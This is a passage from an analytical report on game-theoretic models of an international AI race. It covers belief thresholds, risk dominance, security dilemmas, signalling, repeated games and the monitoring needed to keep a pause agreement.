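Roussel and colleagues write that diplomatic trust and the signalling of intentions determine the outcome in their Trust world. The amount of trust required varies enormously within it. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, the game is a stag hunt when the catastrophe cost C is between about 0.76 and 2.16:

| C | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|
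| 0.8 | 94% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 1.5 | 30% |
| 2 | 6% |

Two advisers could both put the chance of a Chinese pause at 50% and still disagree about what Washington should do because one puts C at 1 and the other at 1.5, and they might well mistake this for a disagreement about China.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research may not remove the need for trust. If the hazard rises linearly with how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when that research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

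### Payoffs that only rank the outcomes

The final matrix that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at, (5, 3, 1, 0), gives a p* of one third. Their previous matrix, in which T and R are both 3, gives a p* of 1. But only the order of these numbers matters, and that order is compatible with almost any threshold:

| R, T, P, S | p* |
|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 33% |
| 5, 4.9, 1, 0 | 91% |
| 5, 3, 0.1, 0 | 5% |

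All three rows describe a state that ranks the outcomes in the same order. Payoffs chosen only to reflect that order can show that a threshold exists, but not what its value is.

The payoffs can support a numerical threshold only if they also measure how strongly a state prefers one outcome to another. If R is 5, T is 3 and S is 0, for example, the state must be indifferent between racing alone for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of mutual restraint and a 40% chance of being the only one to hold back. It is hard to imagine a government knowing its own preferences this precisely, let alone its rival knowing them.

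The matrix in Katzke and Futerman gives a threshold p* of one ninth if it is read as a stag hunt. In the usual reading order, cooperation is dominant, so there is no threshold.

They argue that the critical probability, p*, falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual racing widens, so verification of an agreement could be "far from perfect". But that gap, R − P, does not determine p*. For example, payoffs of (10, 9, 1, 0) have the same gap as their matrix but a p* of one half. The claim holds in the RAND model if g stays fixed, because the gap there equals c.

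A threshold as low as one ninth also requires very large dangers. Suppose that a state cares only about survival, as Katzke and Futerman assume, so that it values a safe victory and mutual restraint at 10 each, and defeat and catastrophe at 0. Let d be the chance that war, loss of control or a seizure of power ruins the winner's victory. A lone racer that is sure to finish first gets 10(1 − d), and each of two equal racers gets half of that. A state that holds back alone gets 0. The threshold is then

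p* = (1 − d)/(1 + d)

Setting d to 80% reproduces the paper's matrix exactly. If d is 50%, a state must be 33% confident that its rival will hold back, and if d is 10%, it must be 82% confident. So someone who thinks the dangers are serious but not overwhelming could accept that the race is a stag hunt and still want very good verification.

### What happens at 50%

A dominant choice is better however confident a state is that its rival will cooperate, so a fall in confidence cannot make defection dominant. The common claim that defection becomes dominant once a state is less than 50% confident is therefore mistaken.

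In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (4, 5, 2, 1), racing gives an expected payoff of 2 + 3p and cooperating gives 1 + 3p, where p is the probability that the other state cooperates. Racing is better by 1 at every value of p, so 50% is not a threshold in this game.

In a stag hunt, the better choice depends on whether a state's confidence that the other will cooperate is above p*, which may be far from one half. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, a state that is 40% confident expects 2.0 from cooperating and 1.8 from racing. In the RAND example with c at 3, a state that is 60% confident should still race.

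*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash's 50% figure, which is a probability of catastrophe from AI, not a probability that the rival will cooperate.

One half is properly used as the test for *risk dominance*, which Harsanyi and Selten (1988) developed in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* to choose between equilibria. For each equilibrium, they multiply what each of the two players would lose by deviating alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

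In a symmetric stag hunt, the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is (R − T)² for mutual cooperation and (P − S)² for mutual racing. Cooperation is therefore risk-dominant when R − T is greater than P − S. This is the same as p* being below one half, so cooperation is the better choice for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to cooperate or race. In the RAND model with g at 2, cooperation is risk-dominant only when c is above 4. When c is between 2 and 4, both countries prefer mutual restraint and neither wants to abandon it alone, but racing is risk-dominant.

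The reasoning behind the test does not simply assume that the rival tosses a coin. van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, explain it through an outside observer who knows that the players will end up in one of the two equilibria but not which:

1. The observer assumes that each player has some level of confidence in the other, with every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely.
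2. A player cooperates if its p is above p*, so the observer expects each to cooperate with probability 1 − p*.
3. The players adopt this forecast as their own belief and choose again. They cooperate if 1 − p* is greater than p*, which means that p* must be below one half.

If p* is two thirds, the observer expects cooperation with a probability of only one third, which is too low for either player to risk cooperating. If p* is one quarter, the observer expects cooperation with a probability of three quarters, well above the one quarter required.

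Harsanyi and Selten ranked *payoff dominance* above risk dominance. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that is better for every player, so they would have favoured mutual restraint in any stag hunt. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and made risk dominance the criterion.

Van Damme and Carlsson use a bet to show why payoff dominance can seem unconvincing. If you accept the bet, you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar one, but lose $90,000 if that person declines. You would both be better off accepting, yet Van Damme and Carlsson expect many people to hesitate even if they could talk to each other beforehand. Declining pays $0, so p* is 90%.

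Cooperation is also harder to make risk-dominant with more players. In van Damme and Carlsson's basic game, a safe choice is worth x, and cooperation is worth 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 otherwise. With two players, cooperation is risk-dominant when x is below 0.5. With three, x must be below about 0.38, and the threshold approaches zero as the number of players grows. An agreement that any one of several states or companies could ruin would therefore need a larger advantage over racing than an agreement between two.

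Neither criterion reliably predicts what people do. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a two-player experiment in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half of the subjects chose the corresponding strategy. A government with evidence about its rival also has no reason to use equal odds. It should compare its own estimate of p with p*, though p is hard to estimate.

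### A 10% risk against a 20% risk

The confidence a state needs before it holds back can be high. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Because the United States ranks defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, it builds, even though it is 80% confident that China would not.

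The United States would have to be more than 90% confident that China will hold back before doing so itself. If survival is worth 1 and the worst outcome 0, then R is 1 and S is 0. T and P are both 0.9 because the United States is sure to finish first if it builds, whatever China does. Holding back gains it 0.1 if China also holds back and loses it 0.9 if China builds, the same odds as in van Damme and Carlsson's bet. The threshold is higher than the 82% for two equal racers because a state that is certain to win gives up more by stopping.

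A greater danger from building would lower the threshold. If the chance of losing control were 25%, the United States would need only 75% confidence, so its existing 80% would be enough.

The 20% figure also combines two questions, whether China would try to build superintelligence and whether it would succeed. If a Chinese project had only a 50% chance of success, the United States could hold back once it was more than 80% confident that China would not try. If the chance of success were below 10%, the United States could hold back even if it were certain that China would try.

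The threshold depends even more on how bad the United States considers defeat compared with catastrophe. Suppose the chance of losing control is 10% whichever country builds superintelligence. If defeat is half as bad as catastrophe, the United States needs to be 82% confident that China will hold back before it does the same. If defeat is a tenth as bad, it needs to be only 47% confident. An intelligence estimate that China is 80% likely to hold back would therefore lead a president with the first view to build superintelligence and a president with the second to hold back.

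## Doubts about the rival's motives

A belief threshold is how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it is willing to do the same. How much confidence is justified depends on what the rival wants, how dangerous the rival thinks AI is, and what the rival thinks of the state. A government can only guess at all three, and a wrong guess can lead it to race against a rival that would have preferred to hold back.

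### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the *security dilemma* and illustrates it with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could seize German trade and colonies. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, overlooked the threat to Germany. He told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas for Britain "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin".

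Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. If attack is easier, T rises and S falls, so a state has more to gain by racing alone and more to fear from holding back alone. If defensive preparations look different, a state that only wants to be safe can build those, and its rival can learn something about its motives from what it builds.

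Advanced AI may do badly on the second test, because a system that finds flaws in software can be used to repair its owner's networks or to break into a rival's, and a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show which it is being used for.

Jervis thinks that fear of exploitation (a low S) drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before choosing. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor reveal itself before responding, but Austria, with strong powers on its borders, could not. In the later American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Someone who believes that a few months' lead in AI could be decisive is in the advocates'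 position and has to act on a guess about the rival.

### Two kinds of rival

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, examines how states can overcome such doubts. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with the following payoffs:

| Kind of state | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

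A benign state has the payoffs of a stag hunt and would return its rival's cooperation, while a hostile state has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and would exploit that cooperation. Each state knows its own kind but not its rival's. A state's *trust*, t, is the probability it assigns to its rival being benign.

In a single round, a hostile rival always races, so p can't be higher than t. With these payoffs, the belief threshold for a benign state is one half. Two benign states will therefore race if each puts t below one half, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

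A state may race even if its trust in its rival's motives is above the threshold, because a benign rival will race if it distrusts the first state. In the RAND example with g at 2 and c at 3, a state needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. Suppose Washington is 90% sure that Beijing is benign, but sees a 40% chance that a benign Beijing would distrust the United States and race. Then p, the probability that Beijing holds back, is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, and Washington races. It does so because of a second-order belief, its doubt that Beijing trusts it, even though it trusts Beijing's motives.

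Distrust on one side can also be enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose both governments know that Washington's trust is 60% and Beijing's is 90%. Washington will race even if it is benign. Beijing expects this, so it races too, however much it trusts Washington's motives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) find in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* that mutual racing is then the only equilibrium.

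They separate three kinds of doubt. *Mistrust* is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do. *Misperception* is a mistaken view of what the rival has done. *Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how much it trusts you. Their example of misunderstanding is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which most Americans saw as consistent with existing policy but China saw as a serious escalation.

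Kydd concluded that tragedies, in which two benign states end up in conflict, are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially when states have good information. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this holds in a game played once, but that if states meet repeatedly and neither knows what the other has seen, a single misreading can start a lasting conflict. Tragedies can therefore be common even when misreadings are rare.

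### How fear multiplies

In Kydd's model, a small chance that the rival is hostile does little harm to cooperation. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that the same small chance can do great harm when states' motives differ by degrees.

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to arm, which here means to race. If neither races, both get 0. A state that holds back while its rival races loses h. A state that races loses an amount a, whatever its rival does, and gains a small amount v if the rival holds back. In the letters used so far, R is 0, T is v − a, P is −a and S is −h. Each state knows its own a but not its rival's.

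If a is below v, racing is dominant. Otherwise, a state that expects its rival to race with probability q should race when

a < (1 − q)v + qh

Suppose that h is 10 and v is 0.4, and that the rival's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Only 5% of possible rivals have a cost below 0.4 and are bound to race. But a state that expects those 5% to race will race too if its own cost is below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10, which is 0.88. That takes in 11% of possible states. Each government knows that the other can work this out, so the reasoning continues:

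| Round of reasoning | Racing is better for a state with a cost below | Share of possible states that race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.46 | 18% |
| 4 | 2.15 | 27% |
| 5 | 2.98 | 37% |
| 6 | 3.97 | 50% |
| 7 | 5.17 | 65% |
| 8 | 6.60 | 82% |
| 9 | 8 (the maximum) | 100% |

Even a state with a cost of 8 ends up racing, although on its own it would have raced only if it had thought its rival was at least 79% likely to race.

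Let F(a) be the probability that a rival's cost is below a. The chain runs all the way to the end if

F(a) × h ≥ a

for every possible cost. Baliga and Sjöström call this the *multiplier condition*. The left side is the loss that a state with cost a expects from holding back if every state with a lower cost races. If that loss is always at least as large as the cost of racing, no state wants to be the first in the line to hold back. Mutual racing is then the only equilibrium, however small v is. In the example, F(a) × h is 10a/8, which is always at least a.

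The condition depends on the whole range of possible rivals, not only on the worst of them. Suppose that 5% of possible rivals are bound to race, but the other 95% have costs between 4 and 8. A state with a cost of 4 would race only if it thought its rival more than 37.5% likely to race. Since the hardliners make up only 5%, the chain stops after one round. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, but so is restraint by everyone except the hardliners. Kydd's two kinds of state have a similar gap between them, which is why fear doesn't spread in that model. A government that worries about a few fanatics in Beijing therefore has less reason to race than one that thinks Chinese leaders could have any degree of ambition.

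The chain also breaks if one state's payoffs are public. If everyone knows that Beijing's cost is 4, Washington knows that a 5% chance of a hardline American government is too small to make Beijing race. Washington can then hold back too, unless it is in fact hardline.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that every state would rather race than hold back against a racing rival. This assumption affects the outcome. If costs in the first example ran from 0 to 12 instead of 0 to 8, states with a cost above 10 would hold back whatever their rivals did. Knowing this, states with slightly lower costs would hold back too, and confidence would spread in the same way as fear. In the only equilibrium, 17% of possible states would race and the rest would hold back. In AI terms, a state has a cost above h if it thinks a second racer would add a lot of danger.

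Fear can even discourage racing. In a later bargaining model, from Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict does little damage and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, it discourages the other's aggression, as in chicken.

### What talk can repair

Governments could tell each other what they intend. Game theorists call such statements *cheap talk* when a state can make them without giving anything up or committing itself to anything. Whatever a state plans to do, it wants its rival to hold back, so it has a reason to sound peaceful.

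Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk fails if tough states are supposed to admit that they are tough and the rest to sound peaceful. An admission would lead the rival to race in self-defence, and the whole chain of fear would follow. But they find a less obvious arrangement that works. They divide states into three groups and let each state send one of two messages, "dove" or "hawk":

- *Very tough* states, with the lowest costs of racing, say "dove" and then race.
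- *Fairly tough* states say "hawk". They hold back if the rival says "hawk" too, and race if it says "dove".
- *Normal* states, with the highest costs, say "dove". They hold back if the rival says "dove" and race if it says "hawk".

No state gains by sending a different message. A very tough state says "dove" because it wants to race against a rival that holds back, and most states that hold back are normal ones that have heard "dove". A normal state also says "dove", because it would end up in more races if it said "hawk". A fairly tough state says "hawk" because it cares most about matching its rival, and saying "hawk" guarantees that it will. Two states that have both said "dove" therefore know that neither is fairly tough, and this gap in the middle of the range stops the fear from spreading.

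In the example with costs from 0 to 8, talk raises the chance of mutual restraint from zero to 44%. There are two equilibria of this kind, and they give almost the same chance here. In the one that improves more as hardliners become rarer, about 19% of possible states are very tough, 17% are fairly tough and 64% are normal. A normal state that hears "dove" still faces a 23% chance that its rival is about to race, but holds back anyway. The chance of mutual restraint rises to 65% if v is small enough that only 1% of states are bound to race, and to 86% if only 0.1% are. Baliga and Sjöström emphasise that the probability of a race approaches zero as hardliners become rarer, but in this example hardliners must be very rare before it gets close to zero.

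Hitler fits the description of a very tough state that says "dove". In 1935 Germany signed a naval agreement that limited its fleet to 35% of Britain's, with no intention of keeping to it. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. Such cases don't test the model, since almost any negotiator can be matched to one of its three descriptions afterwards.

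Talk also can't help if both states are known to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Doubts about the danger itself

The analysis so far assumes that each state's loss from racing is private and unrelated to its rival's. That makes sense for prestige or pressure from domestic industry. But the chance that a rushed superintelligence escapes control is a fact about the technology, and both governments are trying to estimate it.

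Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied this kind of uncertainty in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a *global game*, each player sees the true payoffs with a small error and knows that the other player does too. Even a tiny error can leave only one equilibrium.

For example, suppose that g is 2 and that c2, the cost from a second racer, is half of c1, the cost from a first. Racing is dominant when c1 is below 2. Holding back is dominant when c1 is above 4, because c2 is then above 2. When c1 is between 2 and 4, the game is a stag hunt. Each government has its own estimate of c1, which is wrong by at most 0.1.

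If a government's estimate is just above 2, its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower. A rival with an estimate below 2 will race, so the chance that the rival races is close to one half or more. At even odds, the expected loss from racing is half of 2 plus half of 1, or 1.5. This is less than g, so the government races. A government with a slightly higher estimate can now expect the same of its rival, so the argument repeats for successively higher estimates.

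It also moves downwards from the top. A government whose estimate is just below 4 thinks that its rival is about 50% likely to have an estimate above its own and so to hold back. At even odds, racing costs it half of 4 plus half of 2, or 3, so it holds back. The two chains meet where even odds leave a government indifferent:

½c1 + ½c2 = g, or c1 + c2 = 2g

This is the point at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant, the test that the previous section described. If c2 is kc1, the switch comes at c1 = 2g/(1 + k). With g at 2:

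| k | Racing is dominant below | States switch at | Holding back is dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | c1 = 2 | c1 ≈ 2.2 | c1 = 2.5 |
| 0.5 | c1 = 2 | c1 ≈ 2.7 | c1 = 4 |
| 0.25 | c1 = 2 | c1 = 3.2 | c1 = 8 |
| 0 | c1 = 2 | no unique answer | never |

Here p comes from the estimates of danger, not from a view of the rival's character. A government is sure that its rival will race if its own estimate is well below the switching point, and sure that its rival will hold back if the estimate is well above it. The value of p is close to one half only when the estimate is near the switching point.

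Second-order beliefs cause the race. With k at 0.5, a government whose estimate is 2.45 knows that c1 is at least 2.35, so it knows that the game is a stag hunt. Its rival's estimate is at least 2.25, so the rival knows this as well. But the rival might suspect that the first government's estimate is only 2.05, in which case the first government could not rule out a c1 of 1.95, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments race, although both know that they would be better off if neither did and that the other knows it too.

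The last row of the table is the RAND model, in which a second racer adds no danger. Holding back is then never dominant, so no chain of reasoning can start from high estimates of the danger. The chain that starts from low estimates still leads governments to race if their estimates are under 4, which is twice the racing gain. Above 4, the argument for a unique outcome fails. Both governments might hold back, or both might race however great the danger, so trust matters again in this range only.

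Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, study a game with only the chain from below. A fact such as whether military technology favours attack determines whether two states are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Each state measures this fact with a small error. If racing is risk-dominant in the stag hunt, both states race whatever their measurements, even when each is certain that they are in a stag hunt and that the other is certain of it too.

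The RAND games with c = 1 and c = 3 would fit this description. If a single technical fact determined whether c was 1 or 3, two governments with slightly imperfect evidence would race even if all their evidence indicated that c was 3.

Talk is less useful here than in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Acharya and Ramsay prove that if only one state can speak and it has a limited number of messages, nothing it says changes the outcome. They also find conditions under which messages from both sides fail.

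These results assume that the two governments study the same facts with small errors and can reason many steps about each other, so they shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Acharya and Ramsay add that the role of risk dominance depends on both sides' information having a symmetrical form. Baliga and Sjöström note that sufficiently precise public information can also restore the possibility of cooperation. The two governments might therefore be more likely to show restraint if they publicly accepted a joint assessment of the danger than if each kept a better assessment secret.

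### Signals that carry a risk

Besides talking, a state can try to reassure its rival by taking a step that a hostile state would not want to take. Kydd finds that this works if trustworthy states are willing to accept more risk for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

The model has two rounds. The second-round payoffs are those in the table of benign and hostile states above, and the first-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by α, so if α is 0.5, the first round is worth half as much as the second. Suppose benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states race. Each state then knows whether its rival is benign or hostile, and two benign states cooperate in the second round.

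This is an equilibrium only if neither kind of state wants to imitate the other. A hostile state that cooperates in the first round can exploit a benign rival in the second, but gives up the chance to do so in the first. It prefers to race at once if α is at least 2t. A benign state risks exploitation in the first round to make cooperation possible in the second. If t is below one half, it will take that risk if α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t).

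| Initial trust (t) | Size of first step that works (α) |
|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 to 2 |
| 10% | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 to 0.11 |

Some value of α always works, so on this account two benign states can establish trust however little they start with. But when trust is low, the range of workable values is very narrow. With initial trust at 5%, a first step worth 9% of the main stakes would be too small to prove anything, and one worth 12% would be too risky. Two governments that disagreed slightly about the stakes could easily miss the range.

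Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played repeatedly for small sums of money. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. Cooperation was also a stronger signal that a player was benign when it was riskier. At an α of 0.2, fewer than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round were benign, compared with nearly 85% at an α of 2. But when initial trust was one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. The signal was much less effective than it would have been between perfectly rational players.

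### Promises about the use of victory

In the two-round game, a hostile state gives something up by pretending to be benign, but a state that expects an overwhelming lead in AI may give up nothing, because it can behave well until it has the lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could still convince its adversaries that it would not *trample* them, meaning use such a lead to threaten their survival.

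This restraint differs from slowing down, since the United States would keep building AI. But the promise would also affect the race if China believed it. In the RAND example with c at 3, if the promise raised the value of second place to China from 2 to 6, China's g would fall from 2 to 1, and the confidence China needs before holding back would fall from 67% to 33%.

In Patell and Guest's games, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It first chooses a signal, and China then decides whether to start a preventive war. If China doesn't, the United States obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

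Suppose that war costs each side 2 and trampling costs China 10. Trampling is worth 8 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. Without a signal, China attacks if it thinks the United States more than 20% likely to be aggressive. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of signal:

| Signal | When the state pays | If it keeps its promise | Can it reassure China? |
|---|---|---|---|
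| Tying hands, such as a public vow | Later | It pays nothing | Yes, if the penalty is at least 8 |
| Sunk cost, such as mobilising troops | Now | It pays anyway | No |
| Instalment cost, such as maintaining a foreign base | Later | It pays anyway | No |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit with a third party | Now | It gets the money back | Yes, if the deposit is at least 8 |

The examples of a sunk cost and an instalment cost come from research on threats, where such signals can work, but they can't work here because the aggressive state has more to gain from peace. It would give up as much as 10 to avoid a war, since peace saves it 2 and lets it win 8 later. A restrained state would give up only as much as 2. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Kydd's argument requires the opposite, that the trustworthy state be more willing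 to take risks.

Deposits and tying hands instead reassure China by making trampling unprofitable. They don't reveal what kind of state the United States is, because both kinds send the signal. With a penalty of 5, an aggressive state would make the vow, break it and still gain 3. With a penalty of 9, it would lose 1 by breaking the vow, so it would keep its word.

Patell and Guest find one exception, in which the signal does separate the two kinds of state. An aggressive state might fear that if it left its advantage unused, China would catch up and become a threat. If that prospect were worse than war, and the penalty were at least 10 in this example, the aggressive state would accept a war now rather than make the vow, and its refusal would show that it was aggressive.

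It is hard to find a large enough penalty. Public vows depend on voters objecting when a president breaks a promise to an adversary, and on other countries still being able to impose consequences. A state with a decisive advantage might not need to care about either. Forfeiting a deposit of money could become trivial if AI made the country vastly richer. Patell and Guest think the most promising option is to put computing power at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States broke its word. They think Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

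Intentions can also change after the signal. Patell and Guest calculate that if a restrained government has a probability z of becoming aggressive by the time it has the advantage, China should refrain from war only when z is no more than the cost of war divided by the cost of trampling, a ratio of 20% here. They present this as a problem for tied hands, but a penalty of 9 would hold back a newly aggressive government just as it would one that had always been aggressive. The calculation applies only if the new government valued domination at more than the penalty, or if the penalty had lost its force.

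The United States could instead try to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it or weapons that can fire only after an attack. China would then have to verify both that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed. And an AI that refused to design a weapon might still produce the science that made one possible, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

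All this assumes that China is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think that doubts about this would make China much easier to reassure. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 70% chance that the United States would then use it to dominate China. The combined risk is 21%, just above the 20% at which China attacks. A penalty of 5 for dominating China would not stop a US government that valued domination at 8, but it would stop one that valued it at 4. If the penalty lowered China's last estimate from 70% to 60%, the risk would fall to 18%, and China would no longer attack.

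## Detection, retaliation and repeated choices

Costly signals change what a rival believes. A state can also change the payoffs by monitoring its rival and threatening to race if the rival does. If the threat is strong enough, it turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each state's best choice now depends on what it believes the other will do.

The textbook case is a prisoner's dilemma that the same players face round after round. Under a strategy called *grim trigger*, each player holds back until the other races, then races for ever. A player that races gets T once and P in every later round, instead of R every time. If a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, racing does not pay when

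δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of the report, where T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the limit is 0.5. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which pairs human players with AI players, uses payoffs that give a limit of 0.35.

The threat of retaliation works only if there is no known last round. If both players know which round is the last, both race in it because neither can be punished afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

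### A prize that ends the game

An AGI race may last many rounds, but it has one main prize. In RAND's repeated model, both countries choose a pace in each round. AGI then arrives with probability 1 − n, in which case they receive the payoffs of the one-shot game and the game ends. Otherwise, they choose again.

In the textbook game, a player that defects gains once and then loses many times. Here, a country that starts to race may win AGI in that same round, before its rival can respond. Against a rival that plays grim trigger, it gets R + g − c if AGI arrives at once and R − c if AGI arrives later, when both are racing. That averages R − c + (1 − n)g. Holding back is worth R, so if nothing is paid before AGI arrives, retaliation sustains cooperation when

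c > (1 − n)g

When g is 2 and c is 1, racing is dominant in the one-shot game, but the two countries can cooperate in the repeated game if AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in each round. If that chance is 20%, a country that races gains 0.4 and loses 1. If each country had to choose one pace and keep to it until AGI arrived, neither could retaliate, and cooperation would again require c to exceed g.

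Retaliation therefore shrinks the racing gain from g to (1 − n)g. Abraham and colleagues do not derive a belief threshold for this game, but the same change gives one for a country that must choose between grim trigger and racing from the start:

p* = (1 − n)g/c

Here p is the probability that the rival has also chosen grim trigger. With g at 2 and c at 1:

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Confidence needed to hold back |
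|---|---|
| 60% | Racing is dominant |
| 40% | 80% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% |

A round is best understood as the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and respond. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month, a country that can respond within one month needs to be 10% confident that its rival will cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice. The required confidence rises to 53% if responding takes six months and 92% if it takes a year. At 14 months, racing is dominant again.

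Abraham and colleagues keep n constant, though they note that AGI may become more likely as research accumulates. A rising chance would weaken the threat of retaliation just when AGI was closest. If both governments knew that the chance per round would pass 50% in a certain year and stay above it, they would race from that year on, and reasoning backward from that year would lead them to race now. Governments will not know the year so exactly, so cooperation is less certain to collapse.

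### Returns along the way

AI also pays before AGI arrives, and RAND's full model gives each country an interim return in every round. In the simplest case, racing brings an extra return of d per round, whatever the rival does. The countries can expect n/(1 − n) rounds to pass without AGI, so the condition for cooperation becomes

c − d × n/(1 − n) > (1 − n)g

Even a small d can matter. With g = 2, c = 1 and d = 0.1, retaliation sustains cooperation only if the chance of AGI in each round is between about 11.5% and 43.5%. Above that range, AGI is too likely to arrive before the rival can respond. Below it, AGI is likely to take so long that the small gains from racing add up to more than the benefit of avoiding the danger.

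If the slower pace brings higher returns in the meantime, d is negative and the lower limit disappears. Abraham and colleagues emphasise this possibility, finding that when AGI is unlikely in any one round, cooperation is stable as long as mutual restraint brings higher interim returns than mutual racing. Root's model assumes that restraint brings higher interim returns, while supporters of racing think the opposite. This disagreement about growth matters more the further away AGI is.

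### How much detection is enough

A country can only punish cheating that it detects. Gan (2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*) works out how reliably two countries would have to detect cheating on an agreement to pause frontier AI development. Each can keep to the pause or secretly break it.

The payoffs are calculated from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff (R) is therefore 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. The same method gives 3.2 for advancing alone (T), 1.0 when both advance (P) and 0.6 for pausing alone (S), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

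Monitoring gives each country a probability q of catching the other in time. The country that was still pausing can then restart its own programme, which leaves both with P. It would want to, because P is higher than S. A cheat therefore expects qP + (1 − q)T, and cheating does not pay when

q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32%

This is the grim-trigger formula with the chance of being caught in place of δ. A low chance is enough to deter cheating because, compared with keeping the agreement, a country that cheats loses 1.5 if it is caught and gains only 0.7 if it isn't. But at this chance of detection, a country that cheats anyway escapes 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

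Detection also protects the country that holds back, since it no longer has to watch helplessly while its rival advances. At 60% detection, the payoff from cheating on a rival that pauses falls from 3.2 to 1.88, and the payoff from pausing while the rival cheats rises from 0.6 to 0.84. Gan does not calculate a belief threshold, but these payoffs imply one:

p* = (1.0 − 0.84)/[(2.5 − 1.88) + (1.0 − 0.84)] ≈ 0.21

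Before monitoring, no level of confidence could justify a pause. Now 21% is enough.

| Chance of detection in time | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|
| Below 32% | Racing is dominant |
| 35% | 79% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 80% | 7% |

Most of the fall in p* comes from the first few percentage points of detection above 32%. This matters for a real agreement because Gan finds that both countries would prefer the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating, which is 32% detection. At that level p* is 1, so the agreement would hold only if each country were certain that the other would comply. If either government had any doubt, they would have to pay for more monitoring.

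The two countries might not be willing to pay for a detection rate of 60%. Each gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with mutual racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the prices in Gan's example, spending 1.5 achieves a detection rate of about 49% at the start of the pause, which puts p* at 36%. A 60% rate would cost each country about 2.06, so it would be worthwhile only if monitoring became more than a quarter cheaper.

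Gan also assumes that there are no false alarms. If a country that kept its word had a 20% chance of setting off an alarm that ended the pause, the value of keeping its word would fall from 2.5 to 2.2, and deterring cheating would require a 45% chance of detection. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) presents a repeated game in which cooperation likewise depends on patience and the chance of detection. It doesn't measure either for AI, and its result doesn't cover false alarms.

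### The shrinking response window

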